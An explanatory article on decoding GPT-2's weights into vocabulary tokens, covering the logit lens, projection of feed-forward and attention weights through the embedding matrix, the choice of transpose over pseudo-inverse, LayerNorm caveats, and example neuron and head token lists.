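# Decoding the weights of pretrained and fine-tuned GPT-2 into vocabulary tokens

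## GPT-2's weights and the question of what their token lists show

GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, is a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, which are between about a hundred million and one and a half billion unlabeled numbers, depending on the version. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to label them that takes little compute, by multiplying a row or column of weights by the table the model uses to turn words into vectors and looking at which words score highest. For some weights, the top words share an obvious theme. It is harder to tell how much such a list reveals about what the weights do, and seeing why takes some knowledge of GPT-2's parts.

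### From text to prediction

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, or single characters. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, built this vocabulary with byte pair encoding, which starts from 256 single bytes and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together. Unmodified, the procedure produced separate entries for "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they stopped letters from merging with punctuation but made an exception for spaces. As a result, "July" with a space in front and "July" without one are different tokens, and both can appear in the same list.

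The embedding matrix, E, gives each token a vector. In GPT-2 medium, the version that Dar and colleagues mostly studied, each vector has 1,024 coordinates, so E alone holds about 51 million numbers. The vector for a token, plus another vector that marks its position in the text, then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write one layer as two additions:

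- stream after attention = stream + attention output
- stream after the layer = stream after attention + feed-forward output

A layer can therefore remove something from the stream only by adding its negative. The vector at the top of the stack is also therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything the components added.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer of GPT-2 medium has 16 attention heads, and each head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how strongly the current position attends to each earlier one. Their product, the query-key matrix (W_QK), scores a pair of residual-stream vectors. The value and output matrices determine what the head copies to the current position. Their product, the value-output matrix (W_VO), maps the vector at the attended position to the vector the head writes at the current one.

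The feed-forward part of a layer works on one position at a time. It consists of several thousand neurons, each with two vectors, a key *k* and a value *v*. Each neuron takes the dot product of its key with the incoming residual stream vector *x*, applies a nonlinear function *f*, and multiplies its value by the result. It then adds the product, *f*(*x*·*k*)*v*, to the residual stream.

After the last layer, GPT-2 multiplies the stream by E again, this time to get one score, called a logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. GPT-2 thus uses the same table for input and output, which is convenient but not universal among language models. Dar and colleagues chose the GPT family partly because its output step is a single multiplication. They say that models such as BERT and T5 have a small nonlinear network there instead. They call the space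 with one coordinate per token the embedding space, and projecting a vector means multiplying it by E to move it into that space.

GPT-2 applies layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, before each attention and feed-forward block and again before the final multiplication. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. Dar and colleagues leave it out of their analysis because, they argue, normalisation changes a vector's magnitude but not its direction. Strictly, that is true only of the division, since subtracting the mean and rescaling each coordinate separately can both change the direction. The omission looks repairable. Ferrando and colleagues note that if one treats the standard deviation as a constant, the rest of LayerNorm is a linear map plus an offset, which one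 can fold into the next weight matrix. Dar and colleagues also report that projecting weights without LayerNorm works well in practice, although they do apply it when projecting the residual stream.

### Four sizes, and two sets of parameter counts

Radford and colleagues trained four versions of the model and called only the largest one GPT-2. People now use the name for all four.

| Version | Layers | Width of the residual stream | Parameters, 2019 paper | Parameters, later counts |
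|---|---|---|---|---|
| base (or small) | 12 | 768 | 117 million | 124 million |
| medium | 24 | 1,024 | 345 million | 355 million |
| large | 36 | 1,280 | 762 million | 774 million |
| XL | 48 | 1,600 | 1,542 million | 1,558 million |

GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 16 attention heads, or 384 in total, few enough for a person to look through them all. The two columns of parameter counts describe the same models but differ because OpenAI's original figures contained an error. Both sets are still used. Dar and colleagues use the old figures. For the newer ones, mathemakitten gives 124 million for base in *Add note that this is the smallest version of the model*, an edit to the documentation on the hosting site Hugging Face, and Microsoft Azure's *gpt2-medium* page gives 355 million for medium.

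### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Training sets the weights in stages. The first, pretraining, adjusts every weight to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a large body of general text. For GPT-2 this text was WebText, which Radford and colleagues assembled from pages that Reddit users had linked to and that had earned at least three points of approval from other users. It contained a little over 8 million documents, totaling 40 gigabytes, and excluded Wikipedia. Pretraining includes no separate instruction about what a month or a film review is, so whatever the weights encode about either is there because it helped predict the next token.

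Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. Dar and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned the top three layers of GPT-2 base, with a new output layer on top, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, each of GPT-2's weight vectors has an exact counterpart from before. Subtracting the old vector from the new one and projecting the difference onto the vocabulary might show what the extra training changed.

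### The logit lens

The habit of looking inside GPT-2 through its own embedding matrix goes back to a post on the forum LessWrong by a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*. GPT-2 multiplies the residual stream by E only after the last layer. nostalgebraist did it after every layer of the XL version, as though the layers still to come did not exist, and looked at which tokens had the highest scores. The post calls this the logit lens. (It also uses "embedding space" for the model's internal space of 1,600 coordinates, the opposite of Dar and colleagues' usage, which can confuse anyone who reads the two together.)

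The intermediate scores made sense, although the top tokens in the earliest layers were sometimes nonsense. The next layers gave shallow guesses, words of the right part of speech or register. The guesses then improved and were often close to the final answer well before the last layer. For a passage that broke off at "an aut", the top guess was "oreceptor" in the middle layers and the correct "oregressive" in later ones. For "model with 175", the top guess was "million" in intermediate layers and a comma in the final output, while the true continuation was "billion".

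As nostalgebraist points out, a model could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotate the stream at every layer, and the lens would then return garbage at every stage except the last. The post offers two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Each layer adds to the stream, so leaving most of it unchanged is easy to learn, and training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. This account did not fully satisfy nostalgebraist. It predicts that the stream should resemble the input token at first and drift gradually towards the output, but on the post's first measure the resemblance to the input collapsed after a single layer.

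The lens also missed some of the information GPT-2 was using. In one test, the phrase "when people say plasma" appeared in the first sentence and again in the second, and GPT-2 had to predict the second "plasma". It did so correctly, but the lens showed the word only in the very last layers. The model must have carried the information through earlier layers in a form the lens did not display, and nostalgebraist acknowledges this, calling the method a partial view of the activations.

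### From a hidden state to a weight

The residual stream at a given layer and position, also called a hidden state, exists only while the model is processing a text, so a logit-lens reading is specific to that text. Weight vectors stay the same for every input, and many of GPT-2's have the same length as the residual stream, so they can also be multiplied by E. Earlier work had done this for feed-forward values and for two-layer attention-only models. Dar and colleagues extended it to the feed-forward keys and to all the attention weights of a full-sized model.

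Projecting a weight takes one multiplication and no text, so the result doesn't depend on the input. Running a model over many texts takes more computing time, and a pattern that holds on the chosen texts may fail on others.

Decoding weights with E requires a stronger assumption than decoding hidden states. GPT-2 would decode a hidden state with E if the remaining layers did nothing, but it never decodes a weight. The difference is fairly small for a feed-forward value, because the neuron adds a multiple of that vector to the residual stream. Ignoring LayerNorm and later layers, the vector's projection gives the amounts by which the neuron raises or lowers each token's score. The model only compares the stream with a feed-forward key and never adds the key to it, so reading a key as a list of tokens needs a separate justification.

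### A neuron for months

One neuron in GPT-2 medium makes a good test case. It sits in layer 21, which is the 22nd of 24 because the count starts at zero, and it has the index 400. Among the highest-scoring tokens for its key and value are these, where a hash sign marks a token without a leading space:

> #July, Oct, July, Feb, #February, Sept, #January, Dec, #Feb, Jan, November, Nov

The rest of the two lists goes on in much the same way, through all twelve months and their abbreviations.

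A few dozen tokens drawn independently at random from GPT-2's 50,257 would almost never be nearly all months. But the entries in this list are not independent, because tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. A vector that happens to point towards "July" will probably give "June" and "Oct" high scores too, so a list of months may require only one coincidence. The neuron is also atypical, since Dar and colleagues drew their printed examples from the roughly 5% of neurons whose key and value share at least 15% of their top 100 tokens.

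Even if the list is no accident, it would show only that the neuron pushes the prediction towards months. It wouldn't show which texts make the neuron fire, how hard it pushes compared with its thousands of neighbours, or whether the two layers above it undo the push. The neuron's key gives a hint about which texts make it fire. Months top the key's list too, so the neuron might plausibly fire in the middle of a date, but this is a guess until someone runs the model on text containing dates.

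Researchers have drawn three conclusions from these token lists. Dar and colleagues hold that individual weights can be read directly, with the top tokens describing what a vector responds to or promotes, though they allow that a vocabulary-based reading may leave out other factors. Others hold that one must first recombine the weights, for example into singular vectors (the directions along which a matrix acts most strongly), because a single row or column need not be meaningful by itself. A third view is that much of what weights do is not expressed in tokens at all. Some evidence favours this view, including the finding in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for some models other than GPT-2.

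The months neuron is consistent with each of these views. Someone who favours direct reading expects to find such neurons. Someone who wants to recombine the weights first can argue that feed-forward neurons are the favourable case, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so a single neuron can be treated as a unit in a way that a single column of an attention matrix can't. Someone who doubts that tokens are the right vocabulary can argue that a readable list is least surprising in this layer, because it is two steps from the output, where the model has to deal in tokens.

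## How a weight is turned into a list of tokens

Feed-forward values are the easiest weights to decode. A neuron adds *f*(*x*·*k*)*v* to the residual stream *x*, and multiplying the sum by E gives

> *x*E + *f*(*x*·*k*) *v*E

so the neuron changes each token's score in proportion to that token's entry in *v*E. E has one column per token, and each entry of *v*E is the dot product of *v* with one column. Dar and colleagues then sort the scores and keep the highest, for instance the top 50 or 100. These make up the weight's token list.

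A vocabulary of four words and a stream with two coordinates are enough to follow the arithmetic. Let the embeddings be:

- cat (1, 0)
- dog (0.9, 0.1)
- tax (0, 1)
- law (0.1, 0.9)

The value vector (2, −1) gives "cat" a score of 2, "dog" 1.7, "tax" −1 and "law" −0.7. A list of only the top two tokens, "cat" and "dog", omits that the neuron also pushes "tax" and "law" down. GPT-2's function *f* never falls far below zero, so a neuron that fires strongly has a positive activation, which promotes the tokens at the top of its ranking and suppresses those at the bottom.

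Token scores have an advantage over raw coordinates because they don't depend on how the residual stream is rotated. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that, LayerNorm aside, rotating the residual stream and every matrix that touches it would not change the model's behaviour. The 17th coordinate of a value vector therefore means nothing by itself, but the vector's dot product with the embedding of "July" stays the same after any such rotation.

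### Weights that read from the stream

Feed-forward values and the output matrices of attention heads (W_O) are writing weights, since the model adds their vectors to the stream. The feed-forward keys and the query, key and value matrices (W_Q, W_K and W_V) are reading weights, because the model only multiplies them with the stream.

Dar and colleagues bring these weights into embedding space with a matrix E′ that undoes E, meaning that EE′ = I, the identity matrix. Such a right inverse exists as long as the vocabulary is at least as large as the stream is wide and E has full rank. Multiplying by I changes nothing, so they can insert EE′ between the stream and the key (the superscript T, for transpose, swaps a matrix's rows and columns):

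> *x*·*k* = *x*(EE′)*k*ᵀ = (*x*E)·(*k*E′ᵀ)

The dot product of two vectors with 1,024 coordinates is now a dot product of two vectors with 50,257 coordinates, one per token. The first vector, *x*E, contains the token scores that the logit lens shows for the stream. Each entry in the second vector multiplies the stream's score for the same token. Dar and colleagues argue that if the stream's scores are meaningful, the numbers that multiply them should be too.

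The identity is exact, but it supports this argument less than it seems to. It would also hold for a random full-rank E, so on its own it can't show that keys are readable. It doesn't determine a unique projection either. The vocabulary is much larger than the stream's width, so E has infinitely many right inverses, and they can give different lists. For the key (2, −1), one right inverse of the four-word table gives "cat", "dog", "tax" and "law" the scores 2, 0, −1 and 0. Another gives them 0, 2.375, 0 and −1.375. Both reproduce the neuron's response to every stream vector, even though "dog" scores 0 in the first list and ranks top in the second.

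The usual choice of right inverse is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, E⁺, which gives the scores with the smallest sum of squares. In the example, these are about 1.16, 0.98, −0.66 and −0.48, so "cat" and "dog" both score high. Dar and colleagues don't use it for reading weights, for reasons related to the length of the list.

### Attention heads

The same insertion works for attention, except that the query-key matrix takes two stream vectors, so E′ enters twice. If *x* is the stream at the current position and *y* the stream at an earlier one, the attention score is

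> *x*W_QK*y*ᵀ = (*x*E)(E′W_QKE′ᵀ)(*y*E)ᵀ

The matrix in the middle has a row and a column for every token, or about 2.5 billion entries. Each entry determines how much one token's score at the current position, combined with another token's score at the earlier position, adds to the attention score between the two positions. GPT-2 medium divides the sum of these contributions by 8 and applies softmax over the available positions, so an attention score matters only relative to the scores of the other positions in the same text.

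For the value-output matrix, only the reading side needs E′. The head writes its output to the stream, so E decodes that side directly:

> *y*W_VOE = (*y*E)(E′W_VOE)

Dar and colleagues call E′W_VOE a transition matrix because it maps one set of token scores to another. The attention weights only determine how much each earlier position contributes to the head's output.

Suppose a head in the four-word model has a value-output matrix that swaps the two coordinates. It sends the embedding of "cat", (1, 0), to (0, 1), which is the embedding of "tax". Scoring the swapped vectors against all four embeddings gives this table:

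| Attended word | cat | dog | tax | law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| dog | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| tax | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| law | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

The top pairs are "cat → tax" and "tax → cat". When the head attends to an animal, it promotes words about government, and vice versa. If the same matrix were a query-key matrix, the numbers would measure how strongly one word attends to another.

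Rows are inputs and columns are outputs here because the stream is written as a row vector, as Dar and colleagues write it. However, in a note on their printed lists, they write that one must transpose the matrix to put the input first, which implies the opposite convention. The first version of the paper, from September 2022, prints a pair from one head as "behalf, on", and the later version prints it as "on, behalf". The tokens are the same either way, but a reader who wants to know which one the head reads and which it promotes should recompute the pair from the weights.

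The table below lists all the projections. Its last column replaces E′ with Eᵀ, the transpose of E, as Dar and colleagues do in practice.

| Weight | Exact projection | Projection in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward value *v* | *v*E | *v*E |
| Feed-forward key *k* | *k*E′ᵀ | *k*E |
| Query-key matrix W_QK | E′W_QKE′ᵀ | EᵀW_QKE |
| Value-output matrix W_VO | E′W_VOE | EᵀW_VOE |
| Output subhead *o* | *o*E | *o*E |
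| Query, key or value subhead *s* | *s*E′ᵀ | *s*E |

### Subheads

A subhead is a column of a head's query, key or value matrix, or a row of its output matrix. It has the same length as the residual stream, so projecting it like a neuron's key or value gives a list of tokens instead of a list of token pairs.

The split works because the product of two matrices is the sum of each column of the first times the matching row of the second. Each head of GPT-2 medium has 64 columns in its value matrix and 64 rows in its output matrix, so its value-output matrix is a sum of 64 rank-one matrices. Each of these measures the stream along one direction and writes along another. The query-key matrix splits in the same way into 64 pairs of query and key columns.

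Dar and colleagues point out that a value subhead works like a neuron's key in the feed-forward part of a layer. It sets a coefficient, and the head multiplies the subhead's partner vector in the output matrix by that coefficient. But there is no function *f* in between, so the coefficient can be negative as easily as positive. Reversing the signs of both the subhead and its partner also leaves the head unchanged. The lowest-scoring tokens of a subhead therefore deserve as much attention as the highest-scoring ones.

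A more serious consequence of the missing function is that the same head can be split into pairs in different ways, which give different lists. The swapping head splits into one pair that reads (1, 0) and writes (0, 1), and another that does the opposite. Those lists are clear, with animals on one side and government on the other. But the head is also half of a pair that reads and writes (1, 1), minus half of a pair that reads and writes (1, −1). The vector (1, 1) gives all four words a score of 1, so its list is useless, even though the head's behaviour is unchanged. More generally, Elhage and colleagues say that queries, keys and values have no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture favours one set of axes over another. The W_VO projection doesn't have this problem, since it depends only on the product.

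### Replacing the inverse with the transpose

Nobody reads 50,257 scores. A projection for human readers therefore has to keep its meaning after someone throws away nearly all of it, and an exact inverse comes with no such guarantee. Dar and colleagues turn this into a stricter condition. Let keep-k be the operation that leaves the k entries with the largest absolute values as they are and sets the rest to zero (this k is a number of tokens and has nothing to do with a neuron's key). For two vectors *x* and *y*, they want

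> keep-k(*x*E)·keep-k(*y*E′ᵀ) ≈ *x*·*y*

A test of this on GPT-2 medium used 300 vectors drawn from a normal distribution, with k set to 1,000, and compared the truncated product with the true one for every pair. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the pseudo-inverse scored 0.10 and the transpose scored 0.83.

Their measure is cosine similarity, averaged over pairs, which is an odd choice for comparing single numbers because it can only be 1 if they have the same sign and −1 if they don't. If they did compare single numbers, the transpose got the sign right for about 92% of the pairs and the pseudo-inverse for about 55%, barely better than chance. They may instead have compared whole sets of products at a time. Either way, overall scale doesn't affect the measure, which is reasonable because it doesn't affect a ranking either.

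An exact inverse can fail this test when two words have nearly identical embeddings. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "Monday", embedded as (1, 0.1), and "Tuesday", embedded as (1, −0.1), and that the stream and the key are both (1, 1), so their true product is 2. The stream's scores are 1.1 and 0.9. The pseudo-inverse gives the key scores of 5.5 and −4.5, and the total is correct, 6.05 − 4.05 = 2, but keeping only the top word gives 6.05. The transpose gives the key scores of 1.1 and 0.9, for a total of 2.02 with both words and 1.21 with one. To be exact, the pseudo-inverse has to magnify the small difference between the two embeddings, and a short list then keeps one large term without the other that nearly cancels it. The transpose is more stable but almost ignores that difference. For a stream of (0, 1), it returns 0.02 when the true product is 1.

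The transpose would be an exact inverse, up to scale, if the embeddings were spread equally in all directions. Earlier research found that embeddings are not spread this way, and Dar and colleagues claim only that GPT-2's are close enough. They repeated the comparison with k between 10 and 500 on random vectors, feed-forward values and hidden states from running the model. The transpose did better than the pseudo-inverse on all three, though only slightly better on hidden states.

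For larger k, between 512 and 30,000, the order reverses. Some reversal has to happen, because at k = 50,257 every token is kept and the pseudo-inverse is exact by definition. Dar and colleagues call the reversal curious and don't state where the curves cross. For random vectors in GPT-2 medium, the crossing must lie above k = 1,000, where the transpose still scores 0.83 and the pseudo-inverse 0.10. Lists of 50 or 100 tokens are well below that point, so the transpose scores higher for them. The transpose keeps a high score as k grows only on hidden states.

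GPT-2 base gave similar results, but GPT-2 large did not. In the large model, the pseudo-inverse's score swung sharply up and down as k changed but was still higher than the transpose's for most values of k, so the test mostly favors the pseudo-inverse there. Dar and colleagues have no explanation for the swings, and they still use and recommend the transpose because it is more predictable.

The test is somewhat indirect even for GPT-2 medium. The choice of E′ matters only for reading weights, because writing weights use E itself. A natural test would pair a hidden state with a feed-forward key, but each of the three comparisons pairs vectors of the same kind, and none uses keys. The test also keeps large negative scores, which a normal token list leaves out. It measures how well dot products are preserved when some scores are dropped, so a projection could score well and still produce lists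 that make no sense to a person.

### A key as a detector

A second way to arrive at *k*E needs no inverse. Dar and colleagues suggest viewing the residual stream as a weighted sum of vectors that stand for concepts, where a concept is roughly a set of tokens on one topic. A key then works as a detector, since its dot product with the stream is large when the stream contains something similar to the key. Taking the key's dot product with every token embedding shows which tokens it detects, and these dot products are the entries of *k*E.

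In the four-word model, the key (2, −1) scores 2 for "cat", 1.7 for "dog", −1 for "tax" and −0.7 for "law". The same vector had these scores as a value vector, but they now show which tokens activate the neuron instead of which tokens it promotes. The same argument applies to attention heads, where multiplying one token's embedding by W_VO and taking the dot product with another token's embedding gives one entry of EᵀW_VOE.

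This justification is more convincing than the first because it explains why someone would want the transpose in particular. In the paper's first version, Dar and colleagues had only conjectured that the transpose works because training uses E both to embed tokens and to predict them. Elhage and colleagues give a reason not to take that for granted. A model with no layers would embed a token and go straight to the output table, and its best strategy would be to predict which token tends to come next. They conclude that one shouldn't expect an output table to undo an input table.

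The weak point of the detector argument is that a neuron deep in the model never receives a bare token embedding. Elhage and colleagues use the same scores for a one-layer model, where the scores measure how much each token directly excites or inhibits a neuron. Their formula also has a separate term for each attention head, to account for tokens at earlier positions, and they warn that the approach gets harder in deeper networks because one feed-forward layer affects the next. The months neuron in GPT-2 medium comes after 21 complete layers. Its list is a reliable guide to what excites it only if the vector for "July" still resembles the token's embedding after those layers.

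The two justifications also interpret the list differently. In the derivation with E′, the stream's scores are the model's provisional guesses about the next token, so "July" at the top of a key's list suggests that the neuron fires when a month is about to come. In the detector argument, the embeddings are those of input tokens, so the same entry suggests that the neuron fires when a month has just appeared. Because GPT-2 has a single table for both purposes, the list can't distinguish these cases. (A model with separate tables would give two lists, and one would have to choose.)

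### Biases and LayerNorm

Both derivations leave out LayerNorm and biases, the constants that GPT-2 adds after its matrix multiplications. Dar and colleagues do this following Elhage and colleagues, who observe that one can always imitate a bias by adding a coordinate fixed at 1 to the stream and moving the bias into the weights.

A bias can be treated as an extra coordinate of the weight, but that coordinate belongs to no token, so a token list can't show it. For a feed-forward neuron the loss is limited, because the bias shifts the point at which the neuron starts to fire without changing the order of the tokens in its list. Leaving out a query bias loses more. Multiplying the bias by an earlier position's key gives a term that depends on the earlier token but not on the current one, so a head can favour certain earlier tokens whatever the current token is. The projected W_QK doesn't include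 that preference.

LayerNorm's centring and learned scales can both change a token list, so the claim that it changes only magnitudes is incomplete. Centring subtracts the same number from each coordinate of a value vector, which lowers each token's score by that number times the sum of the token's own coordinates. In the four-word model, centring turns (2, −1) into (1.5, −1.5). Each token's coordinates sum to 1, so every score drops by 0.5 and the order stays the same. Real embeddings may not have equal sums, and centring can then change the order. The learned scales can change it even when the sums are equal. For example, the vector (2, 1) puts "cat" first with a score of 2, against 1 for "tax". Scales of 0.2 and 1 turn the vector into (0.4, 1), which puts "tax" first.

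One can avoid this by folding LayerNorm into the weights, up to a scaling that, as Elhage and colleagues note, varies with the input. For a key, if *s* is the standard deviation of the stream's coordinates, then

> LayerNorm(*x*)·*k* = (*x*·*k*\*)/*s* + a constant

where *k*\* is the key after multiplying each coordinate by its learned scale and then subtracting the mean. The constant acts like a bias, and *s* is the same for every neuron that reads the stream at that point. So the vector to project is *k*\*, which takes hardly any more work than projecting *k*. The equivalent for a value vector is to centre it and apply the scales of the final LayerNorm before multiplying by E.

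How much this would change Dar and colleagues' lists depends on how uneven GPT-2's learned scales are. One could check by comparing the lists for *k* and *k*\*. Dar and colleagues were more cautious about leaving out LayerNorm in the first version of their paper. They listed among its limitations their assumption that a single matrix multiplication is enough, and named GPT-2's LayerNorm as a case where it might not be.

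## The view that individual weights can be read directly

Advocates of direct reading claim that a single neuron or attention head often does one job that a person can describe, and that its top tokens describe that job. This is stronger than claiming that weights can be projected into tokens, because projection always produces a token list, even if the list means nothing. Their claim is easiest to defend for models much smaller than GPT-2, in which a table of token scores is part of what the model computes.

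### Small models, where the tables are exact

Elhage and colleagues worked with models that have attention heads but no feed-forward layers. In a model with one layer, a token can affect the prediction in only two ways. Its embedding can pass straight to the output table, or a head can attend to it and write something at the current position. LayerNorm and biases aside, the logits are therefore a sum:

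> logits = direct scores for the current token + for each head, the sum over attended tokens of (attention weight × that token's row in the head's value-output table)

The value-output table is the projected W_VO, and no later layer can alter its effect. The attention weights come from the query-key table and the tokens' positions.

Together, the two tables give what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which consist of an earlier token, the current token, and a next token whose score the head changes. If "Israel" appeared earlier and the current token is "K", one head raises the score of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset". Other skip-trigrams reflect how the vocabulary splits words. "Ralph" may be one token when a space precedes it but two, "R" and "alph", when none does. Some heads attend from "R" back to the complete word and raise the score of "alph".

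The tables also explain some of the model's mistakes. Suppose a head helps with both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Its query-key table makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its value-output table makes "keep" promote "mind" and "bay". The head's output depends only on the token it attends to, so it must also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the expanded weights. This is a good argument for direct reading, because the weights show why the model makes errors that would look baffling from its outputs alone.

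They also found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly copy, judging by the eigenvalues of the value-output table. When such a head attends to a token, it raises that token's score and, to a lesser extent, the scores of similar tokens.

Adding a second layer makes the tables incomplete. In a two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. These heads rely on a first-layer head that passes information about each token one position forward. The second-layer head's own query-key table leaves out that step, so the mechanism can't be discovered from that table alone. Most heads in the model didn't combine much with others, though, and could still be read roughly as skip-trigrams.

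Elhage and colleagues had much less success with feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard model's parameters. Reading GPT-2's weights directly required separate evidence about its neurons.

### Concepts in feed-forward values

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) conjectured that a neuron's key captures a pattern in the input and its value represents the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues then had people look for concepts in the lists of tokens decoded from the values (*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, 2022).

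They used GPT-2 base and WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 267,744 whole words. They drew 10 value vectors at random from each layer, 120 from GPT-2 and 160 from WikiLM. Graduate students in language processing read the top 30 tokens of each vector and looked for patterns that at least four of the tokens shared. The students described each pattern and classified it as semantic (mammals, for instance) or syntactic (past-tense verbs). For WikiLM they could also choose "names", which make up much of its vocabulary. Each vector took them 8.5 minutes on average.

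The table gives the share of top tokens that the annotators assigned to some pattern.

| What they projected | GPT-2 base | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 37% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Outputs of whole feed-forward layers | 46% | 39.4% |
| The same outputs, not counting stop words and punctuation | 11.8% | 19.7% |

These figures are shares of tokens, not of neurons. GPT-2's 37% means that about 11 of the 30 tokens in a typical list fit a pattern, compared with about 5 for a random vector. One of the clearer GPT-2 lists contains "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi", and another contains "which, whose, whom, where, who, wherein". The share ranged from about 20% to 65% across layers, so patterns were not confined to the layers near the output.

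For the baseline, Geva and colleagues drew 10 vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones. In GPT-2, the annotators assigned 24.9% of the real vectors' tokens to semantic patterns, but only 4% of the random vectors' tokens. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 12% for both, which is the share of tokens grouped by grammatical type. The real vectors therefore did better only at collecting words with related meanings. Ten random vectors supply only 300 tokens, so the baseline is rough, but the gap in semantic patterns is large.

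Geva and colleagues think their figures understate the number of concepts, because the tokens come without context, many are fragments or rare words, and some patterns take specialised knowledge to notice (their example is European villages near rivers). This is plausible, but annotators can also see patterns that aren't there, and requiring only four of the 30 tokens to fit a pattern is a low threshold.

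The results for whole layers support reading neurons one at a time, because the individual values are more readable than their sum. When Geva and colleagues projected the combined output of all the neurons in a layer, most of the patterns were stop words and punctuation, and without those, the share fell to 11.8%. This is encouraging for cataloguing GPT-2's parts but less helpful for understanding what a layer does to a given text, since the next layer receives only the sum.

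### What attention heads write

Dar and colleagues applied both lines of work to GPT-2 medium. They projected W_VO for all 384 heads and listed the 50 largest entries for each. The table below gives extracts from six of the twelve lists they printed. They chose those twelve by hand, and all of them come from the upper half of the model.

| Head | Some of its top pairs | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 18, head 1 | women, Marie; actresses, Anne; heroine, Marie; Mrs, Anne | words for women and women's first names |
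| Layer 16, head 2 | Canberra, Austral; Winnipeg, Edmonton; Alberta, Edmonton; Ukraine, ovych | places, with their neighbours, inhabitants or typical surnames |
| Layer 21, head 12 | Vietnamese, Nguyen; Indonesian, Jakarta; Turkish, oglu; Italy, zzi | countries or nationalities, with places and pieces of names |
| Layer 19, head 4 | realise, Whilst; colour, Whilst; tyres, Whilst; Nato, Whilst | British usage |
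| Layer 19, head 13 | G, vernment; W, nesday; C, arette; R, senal | first letter or consonant of a word and its last piece |
| Layer 20, head 9 | during, periods; within, bounds; inside, envelope; Under, regime | a preposition and a noun that often follows it |

These lists are harder to dismiss than the list of months, where similar embeddings could explain the theme. "W" and "nesday" don't mean similar things, and neither do "during" and "periods", so similarity alone wouldn't explain why they appear together. A matrix would pair them if it had learned how words are spelled or which nouns go with which prepositions.

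The British list includes spellings such as "Aluminium" and "learnt", as well as "Nasa" and "Nato", which follow a British newspaper convention of capitalising only the first letter. In nearly every pair, the other word is "Whilst". If the first word in each pair is the one the head attends to, the head promotes "Whilst" in texts with British spelling. The opposite order would also make sense, since a text that contains "Whilst" will probably spell "realise" with an s. Either way, the repetition of "Whilst" suggests that the list captures one strong direction in the matrix. The head has 64 dimensions, and the others could do something unrelated without appearing among the top pairs.

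The spelling head resembles the heads that Elhage and colleagues saw completing "Ralph", except that it skips letters. "G" and "vernment" lack the "o" of "government", and "W" and "nesday" lack the "ed" of "Wednesday". Dar and colleagues add the intended words next to some of the pairs, including "arsenal" for "R, senal", where R is the first consonant rather than the first letter. The head may help when the vocabulary splits a word into three or more pieces, by attending to the first piece and promoting the last, but this is a guess.

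The two place heads could be copying heads whose strongest pairs are missing from these lists. Dar and colleagues removed pairs of a token with itself, so "Canada, Canada" would not appear even if it had the highest score, and Elhage and colleagues found a lot of copying in their small models. "Austral, Australians" looks like a near-copy. Other pairs can't be copies, such as "Turkish, oglu", where the second token is a common ending of Turkish surnames. The head's associations are also loose, since it pairs "Laos" and "Thai" with "Nguyen", a Vietnamese surname.

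Even a clean list contains only one in every 50 million of the pairs in a head's table, so it can't show that the rest of the table follows the same pattern. Calling layer 18, head 1 a gender head assumes that it does, and even the short list for this head has a stray entry, "answered, Answer".

### Which tokens attend to which

The query-key lists have themes too, but their relations are often less specific. These are four of the nine that Dar and colleagues printed for GPT-2 medium:

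| Head | Some of its top pairs | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 9 | 59, 27; 212, 39; 217, 79; 54, 88 | numbers |
| Layer 17, head 6 | legal, sentencing; judicial, criminal; legal, subpoena; FOIA, confidential | law, with some business and politics |
| Layer 22, head 5 | Smith, ovich; Jones, inez; Rogers, opoulos; Smith, Williams | surnames and endings of surnames |
| Layer 19, head 12 | 2015, 2014; 2011, 2009; 2015, Present; 2017, ADVERTISEMENT | years, with words from headings and notices |

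The numbers head is in the first layer, where the stream contains only the token's embedding and a vector for its position. Multiplying W_QK by E on both sides therefore gives the actual contribution of each pair of tokens to the attention score, ignoring LayerNorm and biases, just as in a one-layer model. So the list is strong evidence that the head matches numbers with numbers. It doesn't show why "59" should go with "27". The second number in most pairs is between 25 and 39, which suggests some finer rule, but Dar and colleagues don't propose one.

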